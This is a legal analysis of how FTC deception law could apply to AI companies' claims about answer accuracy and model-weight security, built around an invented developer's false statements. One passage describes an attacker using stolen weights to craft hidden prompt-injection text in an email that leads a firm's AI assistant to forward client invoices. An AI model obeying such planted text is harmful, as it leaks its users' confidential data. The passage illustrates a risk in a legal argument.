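The FTC is in a dispute about how far it can go in finding implied claims by AI companies. The dispute concerns chatbots' answers, but the method could also apply to security. President Trump ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 affects state laws that make companies alter their models' truthful outputs. The FTC announced a proposal on 1 July 2026, after its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register six days later.

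Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the theory, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems try to give users accurate answers that serve the users' own goals.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect answers that no hidden objective has distorted.
3. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue another objective, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving them.
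4. The company can avoid this by disclosing the objective, but a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

The FTC allows for some ordinary imperfection. Arnold & Porter note that false answers caused by the limits of the technology would not be a problem, although misleading consumers about how often they occur might be. IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes the agency acknowledging that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against other goals, such as brevity and clarity.

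The first step is the contentious one. The FTC supports it with marketing slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it treats as evidence of a single representation by the whole industry.

Bilal Sayyed, who used to run the FTC's policy planning office, objects that the agency has to find an implied claim, not assume one. He calls slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" puffery, and says the FTC would need surveys or similar evidence for each company and each statement. The agency's main evidence about consumers is that more than 90% of the time they accept chatbots' answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this shows people rely on the answers, not what they believe about a model's training. He also points out that the FTC exempts undisclosed limits that companies impose for cybersecurity, though a user whose request the model refuses has also been steered away from what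 they wanted.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) focuses on what the companies tell their users. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic warns in its consumer terms that answers may contain material errors even when they look right. ICLE argues that specific warnings like these outweigh broad claims about accuracy, and that xAI's description of its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking" resembles puffery.

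That argument is weaker than Sayyed's because it depends partly on terms of service, which few people read. ICLE concedes that such terms cannot always cure a deceptive claim, and Sayyed agrees with the FTC that a buried disclaimer is inadequate. The warnings also concern mistakes, so a user would not learn from them that the developer might have tilted the chatbot's answers on purpose.

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the proposal altogether. In their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), they point out that the agency cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although it requires companies to have evidence for their own claims. They also argue that the companies' slogans differ too much to be treated as a single representation. xAI promises "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic says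 it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure", and consumers choose between chatbots partly because of such differences.

The groups' main objection is that the First Amendment stops the government from judging whether a chatbot's answers are accurate enough. That would not help a developer accused of lying about how it secures its weights, because the groups accept that the FTC has authority over AI companies' "security representations". Sayyed would limit the theory to objectively verifiable claims, and ICLE says the FTC may investigate whether companies honour their concrete representations. None of the three comments would therefore rule out a case over a false claim that two people must approve every access to the weights.

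The proposal seems to have stalled. CyberScoop reported in August that it had drawn opposition from across the political spectrum, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still called it a proposal on 19 August. No final version is known to have appeared by early December, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

### Claims to be a safe company

If the FTC can infer a promise of undistorted answers from slogans, it might try to infer a promise of weight security from developers' claims to be safe or responsible. An industry-wide version of that claim would fail. Meta publishes the weights of many of its models, so a reasonable reader could not conclude that all AI companies keep theirs private.

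A claim against a single company is more plausible, but the word "safe" gives it only limited support. Firestone's slogan described the tyre the customer would drive on. A parent who reads that an AI company is safe will probably think first of what the chatbot might say to a child, and an office manager will probably think first of what happens to confidential files. Anthropic's phrase "safe, accurate, and secure" describes how it trained Claude, so "secure" most naturally refers to the model's behaviour, such as its resistance to manipulation. Many consumers have never heard of model weights, and the FTC would need a survey to show that the phrase led them to believe anything about the theft of weights.

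The survey could avoid jargon by asking whether the page suggested that criminals could not obtain the company's technology. People might well say yes if the page also described how dangerous that technology could be in the wrong hands. A developer that advertises both the danger of its models and its own unusual care encourages readers to conclude that it guards them well. Even then, the implied claim would probably be only that the company takes reasonable precautions, which is what the FTC alleged Microsoft had claimed about Passport. That is much weaker than a claim that the company could withstand foreign intelligence services.

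The FTC might do better to rely on an omission. If a developer knew that someone had copied its most dangerous model and promoted itself as the careful choice without disclosing this, the agency would not have to work out what level of security "safe" implies.

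## Whether weight security affects customers' choices

A false weight-security pledge is deceptive only if it is material, meaning likely to affect which products customers buy or how they use them. The FTC rarely has much trouble showing this for a claim about a painkiller, but it is harder to show for a claim about model weights, because most customers never see the weights and would probably not notice if someone copied them.

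### Claims the FTC presumes to be material

The FTC does not always need evidence of what customers care about. In the Deception Statement, the FTC presumes that these are material:

- express claims
- implied claims that the company intended to make
- claims that significantly involve health, safety or another subject that would concern a reasonable consumer
- information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, safety, effectiveness or cost
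- claims that the company knew or should have known were false, and omissions of information that it knew or should have known ordinary customers needed to evaluate the product

Information about durability, performance, warranties or quality is also likely to be material, and another agency's finding about the product may be.

"Two people must approve every copy of our weights" is an express claim, so the FTC would start by presuming that it is material. Suppose instead that a developer wrote on its sales page only that it "takes no chances with powerful AI". The FTC could presume that an implied claim about theft was material if an internal email showed that the marketing team wanted readers to conclude that nobody could steal the model. The FTC says that, without such evidence, it takes special caution before finding an implied claim material.

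The presumption that safety claims are material applies less clearly to weight security. In most cases the safety at stake is the customer's own, as with Firestone's tyres. The Deception Statement does not limit the presumption to the customer's own safety, and drivers want working brakes partly so that they don't hit other people. But the FTC would need reason to think that ordinary buyers worry about a thief using a stolen model to harm strangers. Weight security is not a central characteristic of most AI products either, since people mainly choose a chatbot for its price and the quality of its answers.

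### Rebutting the presumption

In a case about Doan's, a brand of back-pain pills, the FTC explained how a company can rebut these presumptions. The drug company Ciba-Geigy, which later became part of Novartis, bought the brand in 1987 and learned from its research that consumers thought Doan's was weaker than the leading painkillers. From 1988 to 1996 it ran advertisements that showed Doan's beside Advil, Tylenol and Bayer and said that Doan's had an ingredient the others lacked. That was true, but no study had shown that the ingredient worked better. The Commission found that the advertisements implied that it worked better, and that Ciba knew consumers were getting that message.

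Novartis appealed to the full Commission only on materiality. Writing for the Commission, Anthony (1999), in *Opinion of the Commission*, set out how the presumption works:

1. The FTC establishes a fact that triggers the presumption, such as that the claim concerns health.
2. The company must then produce enough evidence to support a finding that the claim was not material. It can dispute the triggering fact or show directly that customers did not care.
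3. If the company does so, the presumption drops out and the Commission weighs all the evidence. The triggering fact still counts as part of that evidence.

Anthony described the company's task as "not a high hurdle", and Novartis succeeded at it but still lost the case. Novartis had argued that the advertisements persuaded hardly anyone, since Doan's market share had grown little or not at all. Anthony replied that materiality depends on how a claim is likely to affect a consumer it has reached and misled, not on how many people it reached. Experts for both sides had agreed that better pain relief would matter to someone choosing a painkiller, and in 1992 a 24-pill pack of Doan's cost 66% more than the same size of Tylenol.

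In *Novartis Corp. v. FTC* (2000), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FTC's decision. Judge Henderson reasoned that a material claim is still material even if the company advertised it unsuccessfully.

A developer that made a false pledge on an obscure web page therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that few customers visited the page. It would need evidence about the customers who did. Suppose it had emailed every business customer that it was weakening a security commitment, and all of them renewed their contracts without asking about the change. That evidence would probably be enough, even though some customers might not have opened the email, and the FTC would then need its own evidence that the pledge mattered.

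### Surveys, prices and the company's own conduct

If no presumption applies, the FTC can rely on a consumer survey, credible testimony, or the fact that a product with the advertised feature costs more than a similar one without it. The Commission used several kinds of evidence against Kraft. Kraft's claim about five ounces of milk misled people about the calcium in its cheese slices, because processing removes about 30% of the milk's calcium.

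According to the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), Kraft's own surveys showed that 71% of respondents considered calcium an extremely or very important factor in their decision to buy its cheese slices. Kraft objected that this proved only that calcium mattered, not that people cared about the missing 30% of the calcium. In another Kraft survey, just 1.7% said they would stop buying the slices if they knew about the loss. The court still thought the Commission could reasonably infer that people who bought the cheese for its calcium would care about such a large exaggeration, and experts had agreed that consumers would prefer the slice with more calcium.

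Kraft's objection would be stronger coming from an AI developer. Calcium is the same nutrient in milk and cheese, so a survey about one is evidence about the other, but "security" covers several different things. If 90% of business buyers said in a survey that security was very important to them, most of them might be thinking about who could read their prompts, or whether an attack could take the service offline. A developer could do well on both and still guard its weights badly. The FTC would need to ask buyers about weight security in particular, or show that it affects the kind of security they had in mind.

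The Commission also inferred from Kraft's conduct that the company believed the claim increased sales. The ABC television network, Kraft's advertising agency and a consumer group had raised concerns about the claims, but a senior executive recommended keeping the wording because sales were growing for the first time in four years, largely because of the advertisements. An AI developer would face the same inference if its engineers warned that a security claim was false and its sales team insisted on keeping it. If the false claim was in a policy document that nobody had checked for a year, the failure to remove it would show carelessness more than a belief that customers valued it.

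It would be hard to show from prices that customers value weight security. Kraft's slices cost about 40% more than imitation slices, which helped the Commission show that a second Kraft claim, that its slices had more calcium than the imitations, was material. But an AI developer normally serves many customers from the same model, so it has no cheaper version with less secure weights for comparison, and its rivals' prices differ for many other reasons. Prices might be more useful evidence if the developer charged extra to store a customer's own version of the model under stronger protection.

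Testimony could be more helpful, for example if a purchasing manager said she had turned down a cheaper supplier because of the developer's claims about weight security. An email she wrote at the time would be more convincing than her memory after a theft had made the news.

### The presumption and policy documents

The FTC's presumption about express claims comes from a remark by the Supreme Court in Central Hudson, a case about an electric utility's advertising. The Court assumed that a business promotes its products because it believes consumers are interested in what it tells them. If a company pays to advertise the calcium in its cheese, it presumably has some reason to think calcium attracts buyers. But the Court limited that assumption to cases without "factors that would distort the decision to advertise".

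A 2015 case against Nomi Technologies tested how far the reasoning extends beyond advertising. Nomi helped shops follow customers' movements by detecting signals from their phones. It promised in its privacy policy that people could opt out on its website or at any shop using the technology. The online opt-out worked, but shops offered none. Nomi settled with the FTC, and two of the five commissioners dissented.

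In *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny*, the majority (Ramirez, Brill and McSweeny, 2015) argued that the false half of Nomi's promise, that people could opt out in shops, was material. They reasoned that anyone who read the policy probably cared about privacy, and that some readers might have planned to opt out later in a shop or to avoid shops that used Nomi.

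Wright (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright*, disagreed. Nomi's website had 3,840 visitors in the relevant period, and 146 of them (3.8%) opted out online. Because that was well above the usual opt-out rate for online advertising, Wright concluded that people who wanted to avoid tracking had already opted out online and did not need another chance in the shop. Ramirez and colleagues answered that the other 96.2% might include people who were waiting to opt out in a shop, but neither side had asked the visitors.

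A safety framework could raise the same problem. Suppose a developer lists ten safeguards for its weights but only nine exist. The developer could argue, as Wright did in Nomi, that the false claim didn't affect anyone's decision. That would be plausible if the missing safeguard were a minor logging tool, but much less so if it were the only protection against a dishonest employee.

Manne, Sperry and Szoka (2015), in *In the Matter of Nomi Technologies, Inc*, went further and questioned whether the presumption should cover most privacy policies. They argued that it suits advertisements because the seller has spent money to persuade people to buy. A company may publish a privacy policy because a law requires it or because officials have pressed for more disclosure, and it rarely spends money promoting the policy. They would therefore make the FTC prove that a statement in such a policy mattered.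 They also complained that the FTC had published no guidance on what evidence would rebut the presumption, which makes Anthony's low hurdle less reassuring to a company deciding whether to contest a case.

A developer that describes its weight security in a safety framework because California requires it has not shown that it thinks buyers are interested. Government pressure could also have influenced decisions to publish before the law existed, since governments were already pressing for such commitments.

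The FTC would have two good answers. First, Manne and colleagues accept that the presumption may suit some privacy policies, such as those of services that deal directly with consumers. Nomi's paying customers were shops, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the people and businesses that read their websites. Second, a buyer who reads as far as the security section of a long framework probably cares about security, just as readers of Nomi's policy probably cared about privacy.

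The Commission's 2019 decision against Cambridge Analytica, which collected Facebook users' data for political profiling, gives the agency a little more support. The company had promised app users that it would not download their names, and the FTC treated this express claim as "presumptively material". But Cambridge Analytica did not try to rebut the presumption, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material*. The promise also appeared when the app asked users for permission, so it could easily affect their decision, whereas few people are reading a developer's framework when they decide whether to subscribe.

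The FTC would probably still begin with the presumption, because the Deception Statement makes no exception for policy documents. A court might give the presumption little weight if the developer had never used the framework in sales. The Seventh Circuit accepted the Commission's use of presumptions only "within reason", and a developer with decent evidence could make the agency prove its case. The presumption would matter more in settlement talks, where no judge weighs the evidence.

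The claims a company makes on a sales page suggest what it thinks buyers care about, and this inference can also help a developer. OpenAI's 2025 privacy page for business customers promoted the encryption of their data but not the protection of its model weights. That suggests the company thought buyers cared more about their data, although it may have had other reasons to leave the weights out.

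### Stolen weights and customers' data

If a developer rebutted the presumption, the FTC would have to explain why weight security matters to customers. The most direct reason is that someone who stole the weights might learn something about those customers.

Suppose a group of hospitals pays a developer to train a custom model on its discharge notes. A thief who copies that model might get it to repeat details about patients. If the developer had falsely claimed that nobody could copy the weights, the claim could have affected whether the hospitals bought the model and whether they removed patients' names from the notes first. The decision about names counts even if they would have bought the model anyway. For example, the FTC brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters.

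The FTC would have to show that the weights contained something from the customer's data and that a thief could plausibly extract it. Whether it could show this depends on how the developer builds custom models. If the developer stores the customer's version as a small, separate file of adjustments to the main model, someone who stole only the main model would get none of the customer's data. Models are also more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data than text that appeared once.

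Most customers don't have a custom model. The developer could argue that a claim about weight security is irrelevant to the safety of these customers' data, unless it trains on their prompts or keeps those prompts behind the same defences as the weights. This route therefore works best for the fairly small group of customers who have given a developer confidential material to train on.

### Attacks on the product customers use

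A theft could also hurt ordinary customers by making the live product easier to attack. Someone with a copy of the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt alter the model's response. They can also test millions of prompts without the developer noticing.

The attacker could then hide the most effective text in an email to an accounting firm. When the firm's AI assistant reads the email, the hidden text makes it forward a client's invoices to the attacker. The service still works as usual, but the firm has lost confidential data because someone stole the weights.

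The risk that a thief will use stolen weights to develop attacks supports a claim of materiality only if those attacks also work on the live product, and work noticeably better than attacks by people who never had the weights. That advantage may be hard to prove, because attackers can already trick models through ordinary accounts. A developer can also make the stolen copy a less reliable guide to the live product by adding filters the thief has not seen or by replacing the model every few months.

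The FTC would probably need security experts to attack the product with and without access to the weights and compare the results. Even a large difference would not be enough by itself, because a danger that buyers have never heard of may not affect their choices. But if the experts showed a serious risk to customers, the agency could argue that the pledge significantly involved product safety and ask for the presumption of materiality.

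### Businesses that require secure suppliers

A bank might send every AI supplier a questionnaire that asks how many employees can copy the model, and reject any supplier with a poor answer. If a developer wins the contract by lying, the FTC can use the bank's records to show that a truthful answer would have changed the bank's choice, so it hardly needs to explain why the bank cares.

A bank's security requirement, such as a SOC 2 report or prompt notice of any breach of its own data, may have nothing to do with weights. Similarly, a contract clause that obliges the developer to protect the customer's confidential information would not normally cover the developer's own model, though a promise to tell the customer if anyone steals the weights plainly concerns weight security.

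The FTC could investigate how many AI buyers set conditions about weight security by examining developers' files. Suppose that 40 of a developer's 400 largest customers had asked about weight security and that 12 had made good answers a condition of buying. That would be solid evidence that weight security affected those 12 customers' choices and some evidence that it affects similar companies' choices, but very little evidence about people who pay for a chatbot at home.

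A buyer might also care about weight security as a sign of general competence. A purchasing manager could reasonably think that a company unable to protect its own most valuable files is unlikely to protect anyone else's. This would make the claim material even if the buyer didn't care about the weights themselves. The developer would reply that a company has more reason to guard its own property than its customers', so good weight security proves little about how it treats their data. That is a fair objection to the manager's reasoning, but the FTC only has to show that buyers reason this way.

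### Buyers who prefer a responsible developer

Some customers may prefer to buy from a company that keeps dangerous technology out of criminals' hands. A charity might choose one developer over another for this reason even if a theft would never affect the charity.

The law has long protected preferences like this. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co. et al* (1934). Lumber companies on the Pacific coast were selling a yellow pine as "California white pine", although true white pine lasted longer and cost more. An appeals court had sided with the companies, partly because it thought the two woods were nearly equal in quality. Justice Cardozo disagreed about the quality, but added that the practice would have been wrong even if the woods had been equally good. He wrote that buyers are entitled to what they choose, even if the choice is dictated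 by "caprice or by fashion or perhaps by ignorance".

*Algoma* concerned the older ban on unfair competition, but the FTC cites it in the Deception Statement for the rule that the agency takes consumers' preferences as given, without asking whether they are sensible. The FTC also quotes a legal treatise's observation that ordinary people regard many "more-or-less sentimental considerations" as important.

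The builders in *Algoma* received a different wood from the one they ordered, but a customer of a developer with lax weight security still receives the model it paid for. A case from the year before *Algoma* is closer, because there the Supreme Court ruled against companies that called themselves millers although they only blended flour that others had ground. Even if the flour was good, buyers who preferred to deal with a real miller had been misled about the seller.

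The Supreme Court's *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965) also dealt with a lie that did not change the product. A television commercial appeared to show Rapid Shave cream softening sandpaper enough for a razor to shave it clean at once. The "sandpaper" was loose sand on a sheet of plexiglass. The Court held that the hidden substitution was a material deception even if the cream could do what the company claimed, because viewers thought they were seeing proof. A developer that cited a made-up independent test of its weight security would be doing something similar, if buyers cared about the result.

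The FTC regularly applies this approach to claims about how companies make their goods. In 2022 it acted against Lions Not Sheep, a clothing company that had replaced foreign-origin labels with ones that read "Made in USA". The same year, Kohl's and Walmart agreed to pay a combined $5.5 million over rayon products sold as bamboo. The FTC also alleged that the retailers had promoted the fabric as environmentally friendly, although turning bamboo into rayon involves toxic chemicals. Pollution from the factory doesn't change how a bedsheet feels, and it mostly harms people who live nearby.

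These cases answer the argument that a theft of weights cannot be material because the service stays the same and the harm falls on others, since both are also true of the bedsheet. But the cases don't show that AI customers care about weight security. Shoppers have seen labels about origin and the environment for decades, and companies use them because they believe people will pay more. Many AI customers, by contrast, have never heard of model weights. The FTC accepts that a real difference between two products is immaterial if it is unlikely to affect what people choose.

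The fact that the harm falls on others is relevant evidence, because people usually care less about risks to strangers than about risks to themselves. The agency should therefore not assume that many buyers would switch developers over weight security. But if a developer advertised that its models would never reach terrorists, it would have difficulty arguing that it thought no customers cared.

### What a survey could show

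Lawyers on both sides often use surveys to settle such questions. IMS, a litigation consultancy, describes them as a widely accepted way to show whether a statement mattered to its intended audience. An experiment would be better than asking buyers whether they care about weight security, because few people like to say that they don't mind criminals stealing dangerous technology.

Suppose researchers recruit 400 people who choose AI services for their employers and randomly divide them into two groups of 200. Everyone sees pages from the same three suppliers, with the same prices, performance figures and promises about customer data. One group also reads on the first supplier's page that no employee acting alone can copy its model weights. The control group instead reads an equally long sentence there about the company's offices. Each person then picks a supplier.

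In the group that saw the claim, 62 people (31%) choose the first supplier, compared with 44 (22%) in the control group, a difference of 9 percentage points.

Some of that difference could be luck in how the researchers divided the groups. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

√(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8.6 points either way, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 17.6 points. If the claim had no effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time, just under the 5% limit that researchers commonly use. The developer's expert would certainly mention that a slightly stricter version of the calculation gives 5.4%, just over the limit.

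How much a 9-point difference in the AI survey would prove depends heavily on the size of the groups. In 1996 the FTC tested how consumers understood health claims in food advertisements, using about 1,700 people but only 60 for each advertisement. With groups of 60, the AI survey's margin of error would be almost 16 points, and a 9-point difference would prove very little. With groups of 1,000, the margin would be less than 4 points, and the same difference would be strong evidence that the claim affected choices.

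Even then, the survey would not show why people chose the supplier. Some might have thought that "model weights" included their own files. The researchers could test this by showing a third group the same claim followed by a sentence explaining that the weights contain no customer data. If the extra 9 points disappeared, buyers probably cared about their data and misunderstood the claim. The FTC might still be able to use that result, but only if the misunderstanding was reasonable.

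The result would also apply only to people like those surveyed, reading a similar page. It would not show that the same sentence affects anyone when it appears on page 30 of a safety framework, or that a family choosing a chatbot would react as a purchasing manager does. A sales trial in which only some real customers saw the claim would be better evidence, because people who pick a supplier in a ten-minute survey aren't spending their employer's money. A developer that tests different versions of its sales pages may already have run such a trial.

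A developer could try to rebut the presumption by running the same survey and showing no difference. Suppose the results were 23% and 22%. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so the true effect could range from a 7-point loss to a 9-point gain. That result might meet Anthony's low standard for rebuttal, but it would not prove that buyers were indifferent.

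## Five statements run through the whole test

Larkmoor, an AI developer, and the events that follow are invented. It sells its models to businesses, runs a chatbot for the public, and is large enough to face the full penalties under California's and New York's AI laws. Neither a court nor the FTC is known to have decided a case like Larkmoor's, so each result is a judgement about what would probably happen.

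### The invented facts

In January 2027 Larkmoor's head of security sends a memo to the legal and marketing teams. The company has built a system that requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, but it hasn't switched it on for its newest and most capable model. Any of 70 engineers can copy that model's weights alone. Nothing suggests that the chief executive sees the memo.

Over the next four months, Larkmoor makes five statements:

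1. **Safety framework, page 34:** "Two employees must approve every copy of our model weights."
2. **Security page for business customers:** the same sentence, at the top of the page.
3. **Senate testimony by the chief executive:** "Nobody can steal our best model, because no one person can copy it." Larkmoor later quotes this on the chatbot's product page, beside the "Subscribe" button.
4. **Comment letter to the Commerce Department:** "We already require two approvals for every copy, so a federal rule is unnecessary."
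5. **Risk factor in its prospectus:** "Although two employees must approve every copy of our weights, attackers could still obtain them, which could harm our business."

In June, hackers working for a foreign government steal one engineer's login and copy the newest model's weights. They take no customer data, and Larkmoor's service runs as before.

The theft alone would prove little about four of the statements, because a government might have defeated a working approval system. But the memo shows that each of the five statements contained a false claim on the day Larkmoor made it.

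### The safety framework

Larkmoor probably did not violate Section 5 with the sentence in its framework, although the sentence was false and the company's lawyers had reason to know it.

The FTC would have most trouble showing that the sentence was commercial speech. Larkmoor put the framework on a policy page because California requires one, and nobody used it to sell anything. The FTC could look for proof beyond the text, in Larkmoor's drafts and emails. Reynolds had argued that the First Amendment ruled this out, but in its 1988 opinion the FTC relied on a 1979 Supreme Court decision that let a libel plaintiff question journalists about their editorial choices. On these facts, though, the FTC would find nothing that linked the framework to sales.

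The audience is also a problem, because customers could have read page 34 but nothing indicates that any did. The sentence has one natural meaning, and the memo shows that it was false. The FTC could start from its presumption that express claims are material, and Larkmoor would answer that it made the statement to comply with a statute, not to appeal to buyers.

If a salesperson had emailed page 34 to a bank as part of a bid for its business, the sentence would have been sales material addressed to a buyer, and the FTC would probably win.

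California and New York would not need the email, because Larkmoor made a false statement about how it was carrying out its framework and also failed to follow it. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably not help Larkmoor, because its legal team had the memo.

### The security page for business customers

The same sentence at the top of the security page was probably deceptive. The page exists to reassure buyers, so it is commercial speech. Businesses that buy a service very likely count as consumers.

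D-Link's marketing used phrases such as "best possible encryption", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A judge would have to infer much less to establish the meaning of a sentence about two approvals.

Larkmoor told customers that it required two approvals when it did not. It would probably say in its defense that no private company can reliably keep out a foreign intelligence service, which may be true but does not answer that charge.

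Materiality is the weakest step because the hackers took no customer data and the customers' service never changed. But the claim was express, and the marketing team had a memo showing it was false, so the FTC could presume materiality on two grounds. To rebut that presumption, Larkmoor would need evidence that its buyers did not care about the claim.

A large sales trial might provide it. Say that Larkmoor had shown the page to 200,000 business visitors, half of them with the sentence and half without, and that 2.0% of each group signed up. The margin of error would be about 0.12 percentage points:

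1.96 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.0012

The sentence would then probably account for at most about 120 of the 2,000 sign-ups in the group that saw it. That would be good evidence most buyers were indifferent, and it could change the result unless the FTC found customers who had asked about weights before they signed. Without such a trial, Larkmoor would probably settle and accept regular outside security reviews. The memo would also help the FTC show the dishonesty it must prove to win money for customers.

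### The Senate testimony and the product page

Section 5 almost certainly does not cover the chief executive's testimony at the hearing. The chief executive was speaking to senators about legislation, which is probably protected petitioning, and was not addressing customers who were choosing a product.

The product page is a separate statement and was probably deceptive. Larkmoor chose the quotation and put it beside a payment button. In *Reynolds*, the company argued that a claim is commercial only if it describes something good about a product, which would exclude a claim that the product is less dangerous than people think. The FTC disagreed and wrote that such claims are "likely to be potent selling messages". Larkmoor's quotation has much the same effect on someone who likes the chatbot but worries about who else might obtain the technology.

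Home subscribers are consumers, and they can understand "Nobody can steal our best model" without knowing what weights are. The statement is an unqualified guarantee, and it was false both because one person could copy the model and because someone did steal it.

Materiality is again the weak point in the FTC's case, and the argument for it is weaker here than on the business page. A purchasing manager may ask how a supplier guards its most valuable files, but a family choosing a chatbot rarely would. It helps the FTC that Larkmoor's marketing team chose to put a sentence about theft beside the button when it could have used a price or a review.

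The result would reverse if the page belonged to an independent reviewer who had found the quotation without Larkmoor's help, because Larkmoor would then have made the claim only to the Senate.

The chief executive is in a better legal position than Larkmoor. A prosecutor could not prove a knowing lie to Congress without evidence that the chief executive knew the claim was false. A state attorney general could still argue that Larkmoor made a false statement about its framework. The company would point to the chief executive's good faith, and the attorney general would ask why a witness on AI security had not checked with the head of security.

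### The comment letter

A federal rule would cost Larkmoor money, but having a financial reason to write to the Commerce Department does not make its letter commercial speech. The FTC drew this distinction in *Reynolds* when discussing insurance companies' advertisements in favour of limits on jury awards. The insurers stood to gain from lower awards, but they were not trying to sell insurance. Larkmoor likewise wanted to influence a rule.

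A deception case over the letter would almost certainly fail, and the audience is its weakest step. The officials who read the letter were acting as regulators. The department may have posted it on a public website, where a customer could have found it, but Larkmoor did nothing to send customers there. The letter's meaning was clear, and its claim about approvals was false. That claim was important to a regulatory decision, but not to a purchase.

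It would have a real chance if the department had also been choosing an AI supplier and Larkmoor had attached the letter to its bid, because the officials or their colleagues would then have read it as buyers.

The federal false-statements statute poses a greater risk to Larkmoor. Its legal team wrote the letter after receiving the memo, and Larkmoor gave the false sentence as its reason for opposing the rule. If prosecutors could show that whoever drafted the letter had read the memo, they would have a strong case. If the department had dropped the rule in reliance on the letter and this had harmed Larkmoor's rivals, the FTC might also bring a competition case like the one against Unocal.

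### The risk factor in the prospectus

A prospectus proposes a sale, so Larkmoor would gain little by arguing that it is not commercial speech. The FTC's difficulty is that Larkmoor was selling shares to investors, whom securities law protects, and a court would probably be reluctant to treat them as consumers under Section 5.

The sentence's warning that attackers could obtain the weights was true, as events confirmed, but its opening words about two approvals were false.

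That falsehood probably matters to investors, because it made the theft of the model, the company's most valuable product, seem less likely than it was. Insurance might not cover much of the loss. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If Larkmoor were in a similar position, its shareholders would depend even more on its security controls.

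People who bought shares in the offering could sue under the Securities Act, and Larkmoor would reply that it had warned them about theft. But investors who are warned that a safeguard might fail have not been told that it is switched off.

The Section 5 result would change if a bank's purchasing department had asked how Larkmoor protected its models and a salesperson had replied with that page of the prospectus, because the bank would then have received a false answer to a question about a product.

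The FTC would probably base its complaint on the security page and the product page. It could use the other three statements as evidence of how often Larkmoor repeated the claim while its staff had a memo that contradicted it.

### If the controls had worked as described

In a variation that changes one fact, Larkmoor switched on the approval system in January, and it worked as designed. The hackers stole two engineers' logins, requested a copy from one account and approved it from the other.

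The case over the security page would probably fail. Most readers would take "two employees must approve every copy" to describe a rule that the company enforces, and Larkmoor did enforce it. An FTC lawyer could point out that no employee really approved this copy. That reading is possible, but it treats the description of a control as a promise that nobody could steal two passwords. The FTC's argument would be much stronger if Larkmoor's testers had warned the company that a single intruder could easily take over both accounts.

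The framework, the comment letter and the prospectus would contain no false claim about approvals either. Larkmoor would have followed its framework, so the state claims over the framework's statement would have no basis. Neither would the false-statements case over the letter or the investors' case over the risk factor.

The product page would still put Larkmoor at legal risk. The company told subscribers that nobody could steal its best model, and somebody did. Larkmoor might argue that the rest of the sentence, "because no one person can copy it", limits the guarantee to dishonest employees. Some readers would understand it that way, but others would reasonably take the first half literally, and the FTC needs only one reasonable reading to be false. Larkmoor would also need to have had evidence for such a broad claim before it published the page, and an approval system that works against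 a lone employee is not evidence that a foreign government can't get in.

### If nobody had stolen the weights

The second variation again involves the approval system that Larkmoor never switched on, but without the hackers. An outside auditor finds the gap in June, and reliable logs show that nobody exploited it.

The likely Section 5 results would not change. Larkmoor still told business customers that it required two approvals when it did not. Materiality concerns what buyers would have chosen, which the theft did not affect. The product page's guarantee would lose the most obvious evidence against it, but its claim that no one person could copy the model would still be false.

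A theft matters more to an unfairness case, which the FTC might bring alongside the deception charges. Without a theft, the unfairness case would run into the same problem as the one against D-Link. The law firm WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC's "Unfairness" Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* compares the D-Link ruling with an earlier case against the medical laboratory LabMD. In that case, an administrative law judge noted that seven years after sensitive information was exposed, there was no evidence of identity theft. The Commission overruled the judge, but in 2016 a federal appeals court put the Commission's order on hold, reasoning that a low-probability injury is not a "likely" one. The FTC could perhaps avoid this problem by making an argument the D-Link judge suggested, that customers had paid for security they did not get.

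Under the other laws, the state claims would survive because Larkmoor would still have made false statements about its framework and failed to follow it. The false-statements case over the letter would also survive, because lying to an agency is illegal whether or not a theft follows. Investors, however, would have much less to recover unless the share price fell when the gap became public.

The gap might also never become public. In October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force announced that developers across the industry must immediately report and fix incidents, Curi reported. A theft of weights would presumably count as an incident, but a missing control that nobody exploited might not. Larkmoor could then quietly switch on the approval system, and every statement about it would become true. That would not excuse the months when customers relied on a false statement, but the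 FTC would first have to learn of them, perhaps from the auditor or an employee.

### Results on the original facts

| Statement | Likely Section 5 result | Weakest step | Other law available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the safety framework | Probably not deceptive | Commercial speech | California's and New York's bans on false statements, and their duties to follow the framework |
| Same sentence on the business security page | Probably deceptive | Materiality | The same state bans; general state consumer-protection laws |
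| Senate testimony, at the hearing | Almost certainly outside Section 5 | Protected audience | The state bans; the federal false-statements statute or perjury law if the chief executive knew |
| Senate testimony, quoted on the product page | Probably deceptive, with less certainty than the business page | Materiality | The state bans; general state consumer-protection laws |
| Comment letter to the Commerce Department | Almost certainly not deceptive | Protected audience | The federal false-statements statute; the state bans; possibly competition law |
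| Risk factor in the prospectus | Probably not deceptive | Protected audience | The Securities Act; Rule 10b-5 if Larkmoor knew or was reckless; the state bans |
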